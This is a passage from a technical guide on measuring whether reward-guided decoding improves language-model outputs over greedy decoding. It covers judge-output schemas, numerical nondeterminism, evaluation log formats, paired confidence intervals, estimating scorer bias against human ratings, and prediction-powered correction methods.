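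Haldar and colleagues used this approach to compare trained models with their untrained versions on AlpacaEval. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, ran at temperature 0 and had to return its ordering of two anonymised responses as a function call. The paper also gives the judge's dated version, the seed, the token limits and the software that generated the responses. Most results in the Batzner collection include less detail.

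An ordering of two responses has no obvious place for a tie. For comparing guided with greedy decoding, a function like this one would be safer:

```json
{
  "name": "compare_responses",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reason": {"type": "string"},
      "verdict": {"enum": ["first", "second", "tie", "cannot_judge"]}
    },
    "required": ["reason", "verdict"],
    "additionalProperties": false
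  }
}
```

The judge writes its output from left to right, so putting the reason first lets it influence the verdict. The allowed verdicts refer to the order of the responses, not the decoding methods, which should be hidden from the judge. Without "cannot_judge", the judge would have to pick a winner even when it can't interpret the request.

Some calls will still fail, for example because the judge reaches its token limit halfway through the reason. The program should check every output against the description, retry failed calls up to a fixed number of times and save each attempt. If long guided responses cause more failures, dropping the failed pairs would leave a sample in which the guided responses are unusually short.

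A verdict can be in a valid format and still be wrong. A judge that always returned "first", or chose at random, would pass every format check. The format can also change the verdict, as Mukherjee and colleagues found when they switched Llama-3.1-8B from ratings to yes-or-no answers. Researchers should therefore measure agreement with human raters using the same function call as in the study.

Low numerical precision in a reward model can create false ties between responses. Haldar and colleagues scored sets of five responses with a reward model running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. In 444 of 3,854 sets (11.52%), at least two responses had exactly the same reward. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so rewards of 14.54 and 14.58 both become 14.5625. The record should therefore include the number formats of both the reward model and the language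 model.

### Existing log formats

Two widely used evaluation programs, the evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, already save detailed logs. Batzner and colleagues offer the Every Eval Ever schema, a common format for results from many sources, and wrote converters for both programs' logs. The table follows their account of what the converters read, so the original logs may contain more.

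| Information | EleutherAI harness | Inspect | Every Eval Ever (version 0.2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation settings and software version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full responses | In an optional file | If the log includes samples | In an optional file |
| Judge's model and prompt | No field described | If the scorer's settings include them | Yes |
| Errors on single responses | No field described | Yes | Yes |
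| Guidance scorer and weight | No field described | No field described | Only as extra settings |
| Two responses in the order shown | No field described | No field described | No dedicated field |
| Link between guidance and evaluation scorers | No field described | No field described | No dedicated field |

Inspect comes closest to what a comparison of decoding methods needs, because its logs can also include stop reasons, token counts and full error messages. The EleutherAI harness stores separate hashes for the source item, the prompt and the target answer in its sample files, so a researcher can see which of them changed between two runs.

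Converting a log can lose information. If a sample from the EleutherAI harness has no numeric score, the converter gives it a score of 0 and marks it as incorrect. This is a reasonable default for a test with right answers, but it would distort a comparison of helpfulness. Suppose the guided responses average 7.5 out of 10 and the greedy ones 7.2, but 6% of the guided scores and 1% of the greedy ones are missing. Counting the missing scores as zeros changes the averages to 7.05 and 7.13, which puts greedy decoding ahead.

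The instructions in EvalEval Coalition's code repository, *Every Eval Ever*, let contributors add their own settings, such as guidance settings, to a schema field called `generation_args`. But the schema doesn't define names for these settings. If one study calls the reward weight "w" and another calls it "alpha", a program can't combine their results unless someone matches the names.

Comparisons between two responses fit the schema less well. Each row for an individual result has one model and one output. It also has a field for whether the answer was correct, which means little for a helpfulness rating. Win rates for whole models do fit, and the AlpacaEval converter keeps them. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the schema only partly supports human preference judgements.

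The recommended ID for a run consists of the benchmark, the model and a timestamp. In EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a commenter asks whether runs of the same model with different settings would share an ID, and the reply is that each run gets its own. This keeps the runs distinct, but the IDs of a greedy run and a guided run of one model on the same benchmark would differ only in the timestamp, so readers would have to open both files to tell them apart.

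For now, it is most practical to keep the three tables as the main record and export a copy to Every Eval Ever so other people can find it. The project's rule for corrections is also worth adopting. Contributors add a corrected record and mark the old one as superseded, never editing a published record, so anyone who used the old figures can still trace them.

### Greedy text that changes between runs

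Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce the greedy text, because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order when it handles more prompts at once, so the token scores for a prompt can depend on what else is in the batch.

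In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt greedily five times: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Four of the texts were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 diverged at the 58th token. A smaller batch can therefore change the text when larger ones don't, though one prompt is too few to show how often batching changes it.

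Du and colleagues, who traced such changes to near-ties between the two leading tokens, also measured the gap between those tokens' scores. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, two 16-bit formats produced different text on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where the texts diverged, the median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. In the texts that agreed, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9. Of the 59 differing pairs, 24 also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens.

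Different text doesn't always change the result. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the same text in both formats 26.2% of the time, but its programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of problems. Its mathematics answers changed between right and wrong much more often. There is no comparable figure here for helpfulness, so a study needs to measure the effect on its own scores.

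Using 32-bit numbers makes near-ties less sensitive to rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that 32-bit calculation helped a lot across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, and recommends it for greedy decoding. However, in tests by Du and colleagues, running the whole model in 32-bit took 38% longer on one type of GPU.

They also tried a fix that needs less computation, which recalculates only the final layer in 32-bit when the top two scores are within 0.001 of each other. This happened on about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. On the same GPU, it raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models where it worked, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. Extending the recalculation to earlier layers lowered agreement from 63% to 44%. A partial switch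 to 32-bit therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Guided decoding can add to the problem because its choices also depend on the reward model's rounding. If rewards come in steps of 0.0625 and w is 1.5, the combined score changes in steps of about 0.09, enough to reorder two close candidates. The guided software may also process ten candidates together, while greedy decoding processes one.

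For each run, researchers should therefore log the number format, the GPU type and count, the batch size, and the exact version of the software that runs the model. For each response, they can log the smallest gap between the two leading tokens, which shows how easily the text might change. Two extra runs are also worth recording:

- A second greedy run with a different batch size, scored in the same way as the first. The difference between their scores shows how much can change without any guidance.
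- A run of the guided software with w = 0. In theory its text is identical to the greedy text, so frequent differences mean that the software or its settings are affecting the comparison.

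## Estimating the improvement and the scorer's bias

Researchers can calculate how much guided decoding raised the score by scoring a greedy and a guided response to every prompt. They can then use human ratings of some of the same responses to see how much of that gain people confirm.

### Paired differences

For each prompt, researchers subtract the greedy response's score from the guided response's score. The average of these differences, d̄, estimates the improvement. Its 95% interval is

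d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the differences.

This interval is usually narrower than one based on two separate averages, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and the subtraction cancels that out. Suppose each method's scores on 100 prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The margin of error is 0.29 with paired differences and 0.42 without them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever possible. (The paper's worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

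If the guided method involves sampling, researchers can generate several responses per prompt and average their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4% for a paired comparison and 1 to 2% with averaging. Repeating the greedy run doesn't help, since it produces nearly the same text each time, so researchers need more prompts to estimate the greedy average more precisely.

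Related prompts need special treatment. If a test has 20 requests with five paraphrases each, the 100 differences aren't independent. Miller's clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each group:

standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of (sum of (d − d̄) within the group)² )

If all five paraphrases of a request always gave the same difference, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be √5 ≈ 2.2 times the one calculated by treating all 100 results as independent. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

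The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model. To adapt this test to guided decoding, researchers could compare two sets of ordinary sampled responses in the same way as guided and greedy ones. If the interval for the difference often excludes zero, something is wrong with the analysis.

When a judge compares responses directly, a win for the guided method counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. With W, T and L for the shares of wins, ties and losses, the average is the net win rate, W − L, and its margin of error is

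1.96 × √( (W + L − (W − L)²) / n )

Suppose the guided method wins on 90 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 70. Its net win rate is 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. Papers should report all three counts, not just the win-tie rate of 65%.

### The bias estimate

Suppose people rate the same pairs of responses, using the same 1-to-10 scale and instructions as an LLM judge. For each prompt, d is the judge's score difference and h is the human one. The scorer's bias is

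bias = average of (d − h)

If the judge gives the greedy response 6 and the guided one 8, while people give them 7 and 7.5, then the improvement is 2 by the judge's scores (d) and 0.5 by people's scores (h), so the discrepancy, d − h, is 1.5.

Suppose that, over 100 prompts, the scorer's average gain is 0.60, the average human gain is 0.25, and the per-prompt differences between the two have a standard deviation of 1.2. The estimated bias is 0.35, with a margin of error of 1.96 × 1.2 / √100 = 0.235. The 95% interval is about 0.11 to 0.59, so the scorer almost certainly overestimates the improvement, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

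The human gain also needs an interval, which runs from −0.04 to 0.54 if the human differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. These ratings would be enough to show that the scorer is biased, but not that guided decoding helps.

Bias can also hide an improvement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates an LLM judge that favours long answers and a new system prompt that makes answers shorter and better. Over 60 items, the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. Blind human ratings of 15 items per version corrected this to a gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the simulation.

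The judge in that example agreed well with the human ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. But in Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a fixed bias stands out more when there is less random error.

Reward models need a different common scale because their units are arbitrary. One option is to record which response each reward model and each person prefers, then subtract the human net win rate from the reward model's. However, random human errors pull the human rate towards zero. Suppose the guided response is better on 60% of prompts and each rater picks the wrong response 20% of the time. The human net win rate is then 12 points instead of 20, so even a perfect scorer would appear to have a bias of 8 points. Using the majority vote of three raters with independent errors reduces this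 apparent bias to about 4 points.

The bias estimate includes every reason the scorer overrates guided text, not just errors it shares with the guidance scorer. For best-of-N, comparing ordinary samples with greedy text helps separate the causes. If the scorer's bias relative to greedy text is 0.10 for ordinary samples and 0.35 for best-of-16, selection accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.35.

### Choosing prompts and blinding raters

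Human raters should score both responses to each prompt in a random sample of the test prompts. Choosing the prompts where guidance seemed to help most would exaggerate the bias, because a large measured gain is often partly error. In the example above, suppose the scorer's differences have a standard deviation of 1.8 and a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. If the relationship is linear, a group of prompts with an average scorer gain of 2.6 would have an average human gain of 1.5, so the bias on those prompts would be 1.1, about three times the overall figure.

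Researchers also need to finish adjusting the judge, using a separate set of prompts, before collecting these ratings. Arawjo warns that even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes the judge fit the rated examples, so its errors look smaller than they are.

Arawjo recommends human ratings of at least 30 items per method and treats 15 as the minimum for the correction described below. Estimating bias precisely takes many more. With a standard deviation of 1.2, a margin of error of 0.1 requires about 550 prompts. Wei and Jia calculate that when two systems are close in quality, finding the better one can take an impractically large number of ratings, even from a perfect annotator.

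Researchers should fix the number of prompts in advance. If they keep adding ratings until the interval excludes zero, the interval is no longer reliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining judges with human ratings assume that earlier ratings don't affect which items people rate next. Other methods let researchers choose items as ratings arrive.

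Blinding means that raters don't know which method produced each response or what score it received from the scorer. The software should shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each prompt. Raters may still recognise guided text from its style, for example if every guided answer opens with "Great question!" Removing the phrase would change what they are rating, so researchers can instead ask raters at the end to guess which responses were guided, and report how often the guesses were correct.

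### Using a small human sample to correct a large automatic one

Automatic scores are cheap, so a study may have scores for thousands of prompts and human ratings for only a hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a scorer's average error from the human-rated examples and subtract it from the average score on the rest. For a comparison of decoding methods, this becomes

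corrected gain = scorer's gain on the unrated prompts − bias on the rated prompts

With n rated prompts and M unrated ones, the margin of error is

1.96 × √( (variance of d − h) / n + (variance of d) / M )

This works even with a badly biased scorer, provided the rated prompts are a random sample. But a scorer with large random errors can make the interval wider than human ratings alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the scorer contributes:

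corrected gain = human gain + λ × (scorer's gain on the unrated prompts − its gain on the rated ones)

With λ = 0, this uses only the human ratings. With λ = 1, it is the same as the earlier formula. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this to differences between two systems and derive the value that gives the narrowest interval. It can be written as

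λ = ρ × (standard deviation of h / standard deviation of d) / (1 + n/M)

where ρ is the correlation between d and h. Suppose the earlier example has another 2,000 prompts without human ratings, on which the scorer's gain is 0.55. With ρ = 0.75, the best λ is about 0.6.

| Estimate | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 2,000 prompts | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
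| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.42 |

The scorer alone gives the narrowest interval, but its bias shifts that interval away from the true improvement. With λ = 0.6, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from human ratings of 215 prompts, and its interval just excludes zero.

The benefit depends on the square of ρ. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ of at least 0.4, at which the correction is equivalent to having roughly one and a half times as many human ratings, and considers a scorer below 0.2 not worth using. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the scorer's *gains* and the human gains. It can be much lower than the correlation between their scores for single responses, which may be high mainly because the scorer and the humans both give lower scores on hard prompts.

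Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations with human scores for every item. They hid most of the human scores, estimated the differences between systems with 95% intervals, and checked the intervals against the full data. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

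With few human ratings, though, the usual test can produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer an alternative called a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how often chance alone would produce such a large gain. This test detects fewer real differences and assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, isn't a safe substitute because Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow for tests with fewer than 100 items.

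### Why each decoding method needs its own correction

For yes-or-no labels such as safe and unsafe, researchers can also use the classifier's error rates to correct each method's reported rate. Suppose 20% of greedy responses and 15% of guided ones are actually unsafe. The classifier flags 90% of the unsafe greedy responses but only 60% of the unsafe guided ones, perhaps because guidance has made them more polite. It also flags 5% of safe responses from either method.

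It reports 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22% for greedy decoding and 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 13.25% for guided decoding. The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends for LLM judges, is

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

| | Greedy | Guided | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 20% | 15% | 5 |
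| Reported by the classifier | 22% | 13.25% | 8.75 |
| Both corrected with greedy's error rates | 20% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 20% | 15% | 5 |

Correcting both methods with the greedy error rates gives a worse estimate than making no correction. This divides the reported difference by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which enlarges it. If the classifier had scored the wrong method higher, the correction would have made that wrong result look stronger.

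*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to test questions with known answers. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.3 | 4.8 |
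| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, fitted to each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead, so fitting a correction to each model doesn't make up for a very poor judge. In mathematics, the judge's overall accuracy on the two models didn't differ clearly, yet using the same error rates for both still made a near-tie look like a win for Qwen. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore not a good enough reason to use the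 same rates for both models.

Fiedler compared models rather than decoding methods, but assuming the same error rates for guided and greedy decoding may be just as risky, since guidance can select the responses that a scorer misjudges. MINTADJUST has a related weakness, because it learns its correction from translations chosen without a metric.

Correcting with error rates can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Suppose people label a random 500 guided responses from the example above, and the classifier labels another 2,000. The corrected unsafe rate has a margin of error of about 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone and about 2.7 for PPI++. The error-rate formula is more useful when the human-labelled set deliberately contains extra unsafe responses, because it allows the proportion of unsafe responses to differ between the two sets. It still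 assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both.

A correction fitted at one guidance strength may not suit another. In this invented example, people rated responses to 100 prompts at each reward weight, and the discrepancies always had a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Reward weight w | Scorer's gain | Human gain | Bias and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 (−0.19 to 0.29) |
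| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 (−0.09 to 0.39) |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 (0.11 to 0.59) |

People rated the responses with light guidance (w = 0.5) 0.20 higher than the greedy ones, but subtracting the bias at w = 1.5 from the scorer's gain at w = 0.5 would give −0.10, which would suggest that light guidance made the responses worse.

### A procedure for the whole comparison

1. **Fix the metrics.** Before generating the test responses, choose a scorer for each quality and record its version, prompt and rule for ties. Decide which comparison matters most and how large a gain would be worth having. Testing three qualities at five guidance strengths means 15 comparisons. If they were independent and guidance had no effect, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level.
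2. **Tune on separate prompts.** Use these prompts to choose the guidance settings and adjust the judge. Keep paraphrases of the same request together, so that none of them appears in both the tuning and test sets.
3. **Vary the guidance strength.** Generate greedy text, ordinary samples and guided text at several strengths, including zero. Use the same model, prompts and token limit throughout, and keep every response, including failures.
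4. **Add a held-out scorer.** Check its links with the guidance scorer, then score all the responses with both. Plot the two gains against guidance strength, in standard deviations if the scales differ. If the held-out gain levels off or falls while the guidance gain keeps rising, collect human ratings on both sides of that point.
5. **Collect human ratings.** Draw a random sample of test prompts and have blinded raters assess both responses to each one. Ask about helpfulness, safety and style separately. Give at least some of the prompts to several raters to measure how well they agree.
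6. **Report the bias.** For each quality and guidance strength that people rated, give the scorer's gain, the human gain and the bias, all with intervals. Add the wins, ties and losses, the number of prompts and the correlation between the scorer's gains and the human ones. If there are many unrated prompts, include the corrected gain too. For the running example, the main entry would be "helpfulness at w = 1.5: human gain 0.25 (−0.04 to 0.54), scorer bias 0.35 (0.11 to 0.59), 100 prompts".
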